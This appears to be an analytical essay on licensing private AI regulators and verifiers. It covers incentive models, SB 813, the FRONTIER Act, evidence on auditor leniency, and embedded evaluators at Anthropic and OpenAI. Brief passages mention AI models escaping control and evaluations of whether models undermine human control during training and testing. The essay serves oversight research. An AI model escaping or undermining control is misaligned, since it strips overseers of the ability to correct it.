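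Government can pay a regulator an amount g in two ways. With a bounty, the regulator receives g only if it catches an unsafe company. With a "vigilant" incentive, the regulator always receives g, but government takes it back if the regulator misses an unsafe company. The next table shows a regulator's profit when g = 1.2.

| Companies' behaviour | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Vigilant, high quality | Vigilant, low quality |
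|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a high-quality regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

When companies are always unsafe, a high-quality regulator expects r_h + g·p_h from the bounty. It expects r_h + g·p_h² from the vigilant payment, presumably because it keeps the money only if it catches both companies in a race.

A bounty of 1.2 never covers the cost of high quality. A bounty of 2 would give a high-quality regulator a profit of 0.2 as long as companies remained unsafe. But companies become safe when they see that a regulator is high-quality, so the regulator catches nobody and loses 1. Regulators therefore learn not to invest in quality, and companies learn that they can be unsafe.

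The vigilant payment rewards a regulator for deterring companies as well as for catching them. When companies adjust to their regulator's quality, high quality pays better if r_h + g > r_l + g·p_l², which means

g > (r_l − r_h)/(1 − p_l²)

With the values above, g has to exceed 1, the extra cost of high quality.

Bova and colleagues model change over time by letting each player occasionally compare itself with another member of its population. The player copies the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)), where Δ is how much more the other earns and β is 0.02. Players also very rarely try a strategy at random. Under bounties, nearly all regulators end up low-quality and companies in the dilemma zone stay unsafe. Under vigilant payments, many regulators become high-quality, but some later become low-quality again. If companies drift into always being safe, a low-quality regulator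 earns 1.2 and a high-quality one only 0.2, so regulators cut their effort and unsafe companies return.

The model supports paying for deterrence more than it supports regulatory markets as a whole. It assigns companies to regulators, so no company can leave a strict one for a lenient one. It also leaves out bribery and collusion, and assumes that government finds out when a regulator has missed something. The published version, *Both eyes open* (Bova 2024), reports that the benefits weaken when the number of AI companies is reduced from 50 to about ten, which is closer to the situation at the frontier.

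Bova and colleagues also compare the market with a government regulator that is equally good at catching unsafe companies. In the dilemma zone, government does better because it never cuts its effort. The market does better overall only because private regulators give up where they cannot deter companies, and so avoid slowing development when the risk is low. But Clark and Hadfield's main reason for using private regulators is that they would develop better methods than government could, and the comparison rules this out by assuming equal skill.

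Giving up is also dangerous when the risk is small but the harm would fall on everyone. Suppose the risk of disaster is 1% and the other values stay the same. Under a high-quality regulator, an unsafe company with a safe rival then earns about 79, compared with 49 if it is safe, so it stays unsafe and the regulator stops investing. Bova and colleagues find that harm to outsiders makes regulation more valuable to society. But this harm does not change what companies do, because they do not bear it. In this example, a regulator that caught 90% of unsafe companies would make safety more profitable again, so preventing rare catastrophes requires much better detection than the 60% that suits the basic model.

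### Outcomes that nobody can observe

Outcome-based regulation works well when bad outcomes are frequent enough to count. If a private regulator's clients drive a billion miles a year and have one injury crash per million miles, government would expect about 1,000 crashes. If another regulator's clients drove as far but crashed 10% more often, they would have about 1,100 crashes, more than chance would normally explain.

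Government would have almost no catastrophes to count, so a careless regulator's record would look perfect until one happened. Suppose government tolerates a yearly risk of one in 1,000 per developer, and a regulator lets each of its two clients run a yearly risk of one in 100. That regulator would still have about an 82% chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe (0.98^10 ≈ 0.82), compared with 98% for a regulator whose two clients met the standard.

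Hadfield and Clark's answer, in their bioweapons example, is to have an expert group judge how well a red-teaming company tests models, without waiting for an attack. This is reasonable, but government is then judging methods instead of measuring the outcome it cares about, and it needs to understand those methods nearly as well as the regulators do. If the group is wrong about which tests matter, every licensed regulator may make the same mistake.

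Government could measure part of this by giving each regulator a model with a hidden weakness and recording who finds it. That would give a rough detection rate, although only for weaknesses that somebody had thought of. It would also help make vigilant payments workable. If government discovers only a fraction d of the cases in which a low-quality regulator misses an unsafe company, the payment to each regulator in Bova and colleagues' example has to exceed 1/d times the extra cost of doing the job well, instead of just that cost. At a discovery rate of 10%, the payment has to be more than ten times the extra cost.

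### A handful of very large clients

Clark and Hadfield acknowledge that a competitive market is hard to sustain if only two or three companies develop a particular kind of AI. With six frontier developers and three equally large regulators, each regulator would have two clients. Losing one would halve its income, so the regulator would depend on the developer more than the reverse.

They propose enforcing antitrust law, limiting each regulator's market share, and making it easier to switch regulators, for instance by having the old regulator hand over its test results. Hadfield and Clark add that a global market would support more regulators. None of these measures creates more frontier developers, and limits on market share would leave each regulator with even fewer clients. A regulator that also served banks, hospitals and drone makers would depend less on any one developer, so broadening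 the client base seems the better remedy, though overseeing frontier AI would still require specialists.

The small number of clients also weakens one of the proposal's main attractions. Hadfield and Clark say that government could supervise five or ten regulators instead of perhaps 1,000 companies. At the frontier, government might have to supervise about as many regulators as there are developers.

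Revoking a licence would be difficult too. If there were only three regulators and government closed one, its clients would need a new regulator at once, and the other two might not have enough staff to take them on. Clark and Hadfield draw a similar lesson from credit rating agencies. So many financial rules relied on the agencies' ratings that government could no longer credibly threaten to withdraw an agency's approval. Government could keep a reserve team to take over a failed regulator's clients for a few months, but it would then need much of the expertise it had hoped private regulators would supply.

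### Switching to a lenient regulator

Clark and Hadfield want developers to be able to switch regulators easily, but this also helps a developer escape a strict regulator. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes this objection to recent state proposals, under which developers would typically choose and pay the bodies that certify them. Bova and colleagues likewise expect AI companies to pay more to regulators they think will judge them favourably.

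Competition on speed makes the problem worse. If a month's delay costs a developer $300 million in sales, it will care far more about how quickly a regulator finishes than about whether the fee is $10 million or $20 million. A regulator may be quick because it has better tools or because it runs fewer tests, and the government may be unable to tell which.

Hadfield and Clark reply that government must watch results and be ready to revoke licences, and that private regulators would have reason to report rivals that cheat to win business. They contrast independent regulators with the 737 MAX checks that the FAA delegated to Boeing. They imagine that manufacturers had instead spun off a safety company supervised by the FAA. Its engineers would not have taken orders from managers who wanted the aircraft approved quickly, though the company would still have wanted Boeing's next contract.

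This reply is fairly strong where government can measure results, because a lenient regulator would soon have a worse record, but it is weak for catastrophic risk, where leniency may have no visible effect for decades. Government could assign private regulators to developers itself, or require developers to get its consent before switching regulators. Either change would reduce price competition, which seems a small loss when the fees are tiny compared with the potential harm. Field evidence from other industries on inspectors who compete for clients can help gauge the danger of leniency.

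### A government without the skills to supervise

A government that lacks the expertise to regulate AI developers may also lack the expertise to oversee the private regulators it licenses. Hadfield and Clark accept that government would need more technical staff and secure funding, and that their model "cannot fix a lack of political will". They argue only that it would make government's job easier, because government could compare data from several regulators and clients' fees would cover part of the cost. Countries could also share the work, since a poorer one could license a regulator that a richer one had already examined. Clark and Hadfield warn, though, that if every government relies on the others, all of them may spend too little on oversight.

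An advantage of regulatory markets is that government can compare regulators. An official who could not design a test may still notice that one regulator found a serious flaw in a model that another missed. The comparison works only if the regulators examine the same model or run comparable tests, so government should require some overlap, even though clients would object to paying twice. If all the regulators hire from the same few laboratories, they may also share blind spots.

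Government also does not need to use private regulators for every risk. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein and Gandhi, 2024) draws on nine auditing regimes to consider which parts of advanced AI public and private bodies should each audit. Public bodies are good candidates to test whether AI systems help people make biological weapons, because the tests may require classified knowledge and nobody can safely wait to see whether an attack happens. Private regulators look better suited to frequent and measurable failures, such as crashes, fraud or leaks of personal data, where even a modestly skilled government can see which regulators are doing badly.

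## Laws on independent verification of AI

American legislators have begun to write licensed private oversight into law, so far in weak forms. California will designate independent verification organizations (IVOs), but developers won't have to use them. The leading federal bill on the subject would require only the largest developers to hire one.

### California's two laws and the other states

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs) and the procedures for suspending them. It sets no deadline for designating the first IVO. Each IVO must report annually on its methods and on changes in its funding, starting 12 months after its designation, so legislators may not see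 a report before 2029.

An applicant must describe its qualifications and the tests it plans to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant has enough technical staff, can manage conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. An IVO may accept payment from those companies at market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. The agency must also consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

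The law doesn't require developers to hire an IVO. Its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, describes a "voluntary flexible framework" in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Customers and insurers may benefit most. A hospital that wants an outside opinion on a model can't easily tell a good assessor from a bad one, and a state list would narrow the choice, but the hospital itself would have to demand the assessment.

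Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, at the same time. It creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026). The registry is for AI auditors in general, whereas SB 813 reserves the title of IVO for auditors that have shown the agency they can assess AI risks.

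Virginia's law only commissions a study of independent verification, and Connecticut's sets up a pilot. Illinois has gone further, and since July its law has required major frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year. This creates demand for audits, while California is still working out who is qualified to carry them out. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the frontier AI laws of Illinois, California and New York.

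### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

The federal proposal began as the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill overriding state AI laws. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to act.

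The draft was 269 pages long. Besides frontier safety, it covered a voluntary federal testing programme and the disclosure of layoffs caused by AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. It already defined IVOs and the test they would apply, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Seven weeks later, the two sponsors introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls this speed remarkable. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists four more sponsors of the bill, two from each party.

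The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, applies to any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Duties then grow with the company's size, measured over the previous three years:

- A large frontier developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. It must publish a safety framework and pay an outside auditor to check every year that it follows the framework.
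- A very large frontier developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion. It must also retain a federally licensed IVO to judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough.

A company needs an IVO only if it meets both financial tests. One that had spent $15 billion on AI but earned only $2 billion would need the annual audit but not an IVO, even though its models might be as dangerous as any other company's.

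The official in charge could raise these thresholds but not lower them. The bill directs that official to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, although these are a reason to lower the compute threshold. According to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. The company could still count as a frontier developer if it has trained a larger model, but the duties for "frontier models" would not apply to the smaller ones.

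### A test that weighs benefits against catastrophe

IVOs would judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to make a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A catastrophe is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident counts only if the model helped with a weapon, committed a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control.

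Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and had a 4% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $40 billion, so the model passes. If another $100 million of safety work would halve the risk, it would reduce the expected harm by $20 billion. The test does not require this work, because the benefits already exceed the expected harm. Shavell's rule for optimal care would require it, since that rule compares the cost of each precaution with the harm it prevents.

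A more dangerous model may still pass if it is also more useful. Drug regulators accept similar trade-offs, but a cancer patient who risks a side effect also stands to gain from the drug, while the victims of an AI catastrophe might never have used the model. The bill does not specify whose benefits count or what value to put on a death.

Supporters see this breadth as a strength. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, prefers licensed verifiers to detailed technical standards in a statute because verifiers can change their methods as the technology changes. Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, praises the bill for setting one public standard and letting competing organisations improve their methods. That flexibility is a problem when nobody can measure the risk well. Two competent IVOs could put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and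 10%, and the developer would have good reason to prefer the one with the lower estimate.

### Who picks the IVO, and what follows a bad report

Under section 5, the developer "shall retain" a licensed IVO, so the developer chooses which one to hire. The section has no rule on payment. Presumably the developer would pay, and the Commerce Department would have to address the resulting conflict of interest in its regulations, which must cover IVOs' funding and their independence from the AI industry. The rules for the simpler annual audit are stricter as written, because they forbid payment that depends on the result and bar the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other.

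Section 5 does not stop a developer from replacing an IVO that has criticised it. However, the government could order an extra assessment to check an earlier finding, which would make it harder for developers to benefit from hiring a lenient IVO.

The IVO would report to the government and the developer simultaneously at least every six months. After a critical report, the developer would have 14 days to describe how it is carrying out the recommended corrections. The IVO would then have a week to give its opinion of that response. By day 30, the developer would have to send the government a summary that includes the opinion, and publish the original report with permitted redactions.

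A developer that refuses to hire an IVO, withholds information or skips one of these steps faces a fine of up to $1 million a day for each violation. But section 5 does not make it an offence to fail the benefit-risk test, or to promise a correction and not make it. The maximum fine is also modest. The smallest company in the top tier, with revenue of $5 billion over three years, takes in about $4.6 million a day, so one violation would cost even that company less than a quarter of its daily revenue. The attorney general could also ask a court to order a developer to comply with the bill.

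Under the bill, an IVO that finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could get a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. The penalty for breaking the order would be up to $10 million a day for each violation, and wilful violations would be crimes.

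That is roughly the procedure Anthropic lacked when the Commerce Department halted Fable and Mythos in June. It would also be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The department might still use export law by citing a different reason, such as keeping a model from foreign military intelligence.

Except in an emergency, the developer would not need approval to release a model. It could release several new models between two regular reports, although the IVO would have to file a supplementary report within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. The assessments would also cover models that the developer uses only internally, which would not be covered by a licence required only for release.

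### How an IVO would lose its licence

The Commerce Department would have to revoke the licence of an IVO that had submitted a misleading plan, seriously departed from its plan, lost its independence, neglected its duties or let its methods become obsolete. It would also have to do so if models the IVO had verified failed the benefit-risk test, unless the IVO showed that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make.

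This resembles the "vigilant" payment in Bova and colleagues' model, because an IVO that misses a danger loses its future income. That threat would give an IVO a reason to report every doubtful safeguard, which counteracts the wish to please a client. But it depends on somebody else discovering what the IVO missed, which could take years for a rare catastrophe unless the government regularly ordered a second assessment.

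A careless IVO would face almost no penalty except losing its licence. The bill protects a licensed IVO from lawsuits over any catastrophe caused by a model it assessed, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Victims would have to prove that misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. If a cyberattack destroyed $100 billion of property but injured nobody, the property's owners could not sue the IVO even if it had lied. Some protection is reasonable, since no small firm of specialists could pay for a catastrophe or easily insure against one, but protecting an IVO that lies is much harder to defend.

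The system would also depend on a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill creates this post in one line of its definitions. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules and several other sets of regulations. The largest developers would have to hire an IVO within a year of the first licence being granted to an IVO with room for clients, so the duty would never begin if no suitable IVO applied. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027 and the first such licence came a year later, the deadline would be January 2029.

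Supporters still see an improvement over the government's improvised reviews. A member of the Carnegie Endowment's technology team, quoted by Capitol Releases, expects federal third-party evaluation to build capacity quickly and give real insight into developers' internal use of their models. That insight depends partly on employees being willing to talk. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The omission is serious because an IVO can ask only for records it has reason to think exist. For example, the FAA did not know about the alarming simulator test of MCAS, although Boeing employees did.

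### Trahan's revision

Trahan produced a revised bill late in 2026. According to Hashim and colleagues, it keeps a new regulator in the Commerce Department, a system of evaluations and the government's power to block dangerous models. It remains the least prescriptive of the three main frontier bills.

The largest change is that the revised bill would no longer override stronger state laws. The July version barred states from imposing new transparency, outside audit or incident reporting duties on frontier developers, and its sponsors named the California, New York and Illinois statutes as targets in their summary. Under the revision, Illinois could keep its compulsory audits.

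Frontier developers may have to hire external safety auditors before Congress votes on legislation on independent verification. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given developers until 31 December 2026 to do so.

The table compares California's law with the two kinds of outside review in the FRONTIER Act as introduced.

| | SB 813 | FRONTIER Act: annual audit | FRONTIER Act: IVO assessment |
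|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law | Bill | Bill |
| Mandatory? | No | Yes, for large developers | Yes, for very large developers |
| Who licenses the reviewer? | State agency designates it | Nobody, but it must show competence | Commerce Department |
| Who pays? | The assessed company may pay | The developer may pay | Section 5 does not specify |
| May pay depend on the result? | No | No | Left to regulations |
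| Legal effect | Relevant in a lawsuit, but does not decide it | Developer must publish a redacted report | Developer must respond and publish; an urgent danger can lead to suspension |

### The dispute over safe harbours

The first draft of SB 813, in 2025, was much more favourable to developers. It included a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for a company that has met a stated standard. The state's attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would have gained protection from suits over personal injury and property damage.

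The enacted law gives developers very little legal protection. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A jury may hear about the audit and still find the developer negligent. American courts already treat ordinary industry practice similarly. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, although few tugs carried them at the time.

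The wording also refers only to the fact that someone performed an audit, not to what the audit found. A developer could therefore mention an audit whose warnings it had ignored, though the victim's lawyers would presumably show the jury those warnings.

The change affects whether a voluntary audit is worth buying. Suppose a developer expects a $100 million claim and has a 40% chance of losing, so its expected loss is $40 million. Full immunity would save it all $40 million. A presumption that it took reasonable care, which the victim could rebut, might halve its chance of losing and save $20 million. Under the enacted rule, the jury merely hears about the audit, which might cut the chance to 38% and save $2 million. A $5 million audit would therefore be worth buying under immunity or the presumption, but not under the enacted rule.

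An audit can make a developer's position worse, because if the developer does not fix a flaw the audit finds, the report becomes evidence that it knew of the danger. This is the best argument for a safe harbour, since without one a voluntary scheme may attract mainly companies that expect a clean result. Fathom backed the bargain in the 2025 draft, under which developers would accept closer scrutiny in return for legal certainty.

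Critics reply that if a certified model injures someone and the developer is immune, the victim bears the loss. If IVOs were also protected, as under the FRONTIER Act, many victims would have nobody to sue. Immunity also removes the pressure on an unusually dangerous company to do more than the standard requires, and that pressure is a large part of Shavell's case for combining liability with regulation. LawAI's objection that developers would choose and pay their own IVOs is most serious here, because certification would determine whether an injured person could recover anything.

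The large developers disagree about federal legislation, but at least one will accept compulsory review without a shield. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top OpenAI executive endorsed required third-party reviews. OpenAI already lets some outside evaluators work inside the company, so a legal duty would place on its rivals a burden that it already partly bears.

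Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today.

Fathom also supports the FRONTIER Act, which protects verifiers, but not developers, from lawsuits. The bill doesn't need a safe harbour for developers because it compels the largest ones to take part. A legislature that is willing to require verification therefore has little reason to limit victims' right to sue developers. A state that insists on a voluntary scheme has a better case for giving developers some protection, but a presumption in their favour that victims can rebut would be safer than immunity. It would reward developers for submitting to review and still let a court examine a certificate that the reviewer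 should not have issued.

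## What happens when companies pay their own auditors

California's SB 813 forbids making an AI assessor's pay depend on the result of its assessment, but an assessor that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence on how much this incentive matters and what helps comes from audits of polluting factories in India.

### A trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories with a high potential to pollute in the state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit. Most of the medium-sized ones choose and pay a private firm to do it. As safeguards, audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit a plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing false reports could lose its certificate. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common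 kind, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors presumably made up some of their readings.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative. They studied all 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat that had to hire private auditors. They put 233 randomly chosen plants under a new system for two years and left the other 240 under the old one.

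The new system changed several things at once. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

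The researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Audits at those plants falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit 29% of the time. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they would probably attract less attention than a spotless result. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems. These firms reported more honestly at the plants the researchers had assigned to them than at their other plants, so better incentives explain the improvement, not just better auditors joining the trial.

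Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations at plants under the new system, a modest drop compared with the differences between plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. They also faced the greatest risk from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, which include cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit. However, roughly 30% of plants in both groups filed no audit, and better auditors could not affect those plants.

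The trial cannot show which change mattered most. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself, but they argue that the changes depend on one another. If nobody repeats the readings, a well-paid auditor can keep the fee and still take a bribe. Repeating them does little good if auditors can still win the next contract through a reputation for leniency. California's ban on making auditors' pay depend on the result resembles only one of these changes.

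### Garages and credit rating agencies

Letting customers choose their inspector is most harmful when they can easily find a lenient one. In New York State, private garages test vehicles' emissions. Drivers want to pass, and most of the harm from the exhaust falls on other people. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett et al., 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors passed vehicles more often. They were also more likely to lose the customers they failed, which suggests that drivers were looking for lenient garages. Because prices were restricted, garages had little to compete on besides leniency, and new garages seem to have used it to attract business.

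This was not an experiment, and garages in crowded areas may see different cars. But outright fraud did happen. Automotive Fleet (2011) reported the arrest of four New York City inspectors accused of issuing more than 7,000 certificates for untested vehicles. The arrests followed an undercover investigation by three state agencies, which costs much more than reading the garages' paperwork.

The evidence on credit ratings is less clear. A company that issues bonds usually pays the agency that rates them, and for decades Moody's and S&P dominated the business. Then Fitch won a substantial share, more in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used these differences to study how competition affected the two older agencies. As Fitch's share grew, the ratings from Moody's and S&P rose. These ratings also became worse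 at predicting default and less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded, which suggests that they did not rise simply because companies had become safer.

*Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined Fitch's growth and found no such inflation after allowing for unmeasured differences between industries. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of government bonds from 2000 to 2016, found that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. DBRS seems to have been fairly lenient, though pressure from regulators reduced the temptation to inflate ratings.

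One likely reason for the difference is that investors lose money on bad ratings and may stop trusting the agency, whereas hardly anybody cares which garage passed a car. AI evaluators probably fall in between, because other researchers read their reports closely but few customers could tell a thorough assessment from a superficial one.

### The PIP breast implants

An auditor can also fail by seeing only what its client wants it to see. In Europe, the maker of a high-risk medical device needs a certificate from a "notified body", which is usually a private organisation. A national government authorises these bodies, and the manufacturer chooses and pays the one it uses. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) chose TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection firm, to certify its breast implants.

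PIP filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, but announced every visit, and PIP's staff hid the evidence beforehand. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010 after reports of unusually frequent ruptures. By then, about 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants.

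A French court sentenced PIP's founder to four years in prison, but the company was bankrupt, so victims sued TÜV Rheinland. In 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine the implants or check the manufacturer's business records, but had to act if they had evidence of a problem. A Paris appeals court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. European law now requires notified bodies to make a surprise visit at least once every five years.

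PIP deceived its auditor, so this case is weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial that taking payment from clients corrupts auditors. A government inspector who announced every visit would probably have missed the silicone too. But an auditor that wants to keep a client has little reason to look for problems it has no duty to find, and checking PIP's purchasing records might have exposed the fraud years earlier.

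### Rechecking auditors after Enron

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding its debts from investors. In 2000, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, mainly consulting. Andersen lost its clients, was convicted of a crime and stopped auditing public companies in 2002. The Supreme Court later overturned the conviction.

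The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 let companies keep paying their own auditors but required independent directors, not executives, to choose them. It barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audited. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit that registers audit firms, inspects some of their audits and can fine or ban the firms. The board is funded mainly by a levy on public companies, so it does not depend on the auditors it inspects for money. As Duflo and colleagues note, three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also wanted to make companies change auditors periodically, but Congress did not require it.

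Some of the best evidence that inspections help comes from comparing countries that admit the board's inspectors with countries that have refused. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) studied foreign companies listed in the United States. Auditors the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business, and they reported more weaknesses in financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways, but the results fit those from Gujarat, where auditors also behaved better when somebody might repeat their work.

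Audits are still far from reliable. Inspectors found that the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion in 46% of the audits the board reviewed in 2023 and 39% of those it reviewed in 2024. The board deliberately picks risky audits, so the share among all audits is presumably lower.

Auditors have also cheated on the inspections. Staff at KPMG, one of the four largest firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect and improved the paperwork before the inspectors arrived. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

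### What Anthropic and OpenAI let evaluators do

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished AI models shortly before release. The evaluator Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst risks arise earlier, while the developer is using the model internally. Many of these risks also depend on the developer's own controls, which nobody can examine by testing the model. An evaluator that sees only the finished model is much like TÜV Rheinland, which inspected PIP without seeing its purchasing records.

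Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of AI systems. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the assessments but can require redactions.

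METR is funded by donations and a small contract with the European Union's AI Office. It has taken no money from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free computing credit from them, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Anthropic says its evaluators should own no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially.

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, and the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff.

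Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's results. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and say whether METR's findings depended on what was missing. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster.

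METR was still willing to contradict Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders cannot easily judge who was right. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, conceded that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work", and Anthropic refused when a committee of British MPs asked for the missing evidence.

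OpenAI's terms are tighter. In November it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says the assessors will publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Each assessor works within an agreed scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine human control during training, testing and internal use. Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work.

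Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can examine a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can also see some of OpenAI's internal tests, many transcripts, and documents supporting its safety cases. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for anything more, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

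OpenAI must approve each member of the team and may request redactions of non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, because a public report is most valuable when the public cannot test the model. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear complaints about access or redactions.

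Sam Altman had promised evaluators "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but sees the terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

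### What the AI arrangements still lack

The table compares the Gujarat trial with the two AI arrangements whose terms are clearest.

| | Gujarat trial | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor? | Researchers, at random | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff |
| Who pays? | A central fund | METR's donors, with free computing credit from Anthropic | Not OpenAI, except for computing, devices and workspace |
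| Who sees the full findings? | The plant and the regulator | METR and Anthropic | Transluce, OpenAI and a committee of its foundation's board |
| Who rechecks them? | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings | No announced recheck | No announced recheck |
| What can a bad auditor lose? | Pay, and possibly its certificate | Reputation and future access | Reputation and future access |

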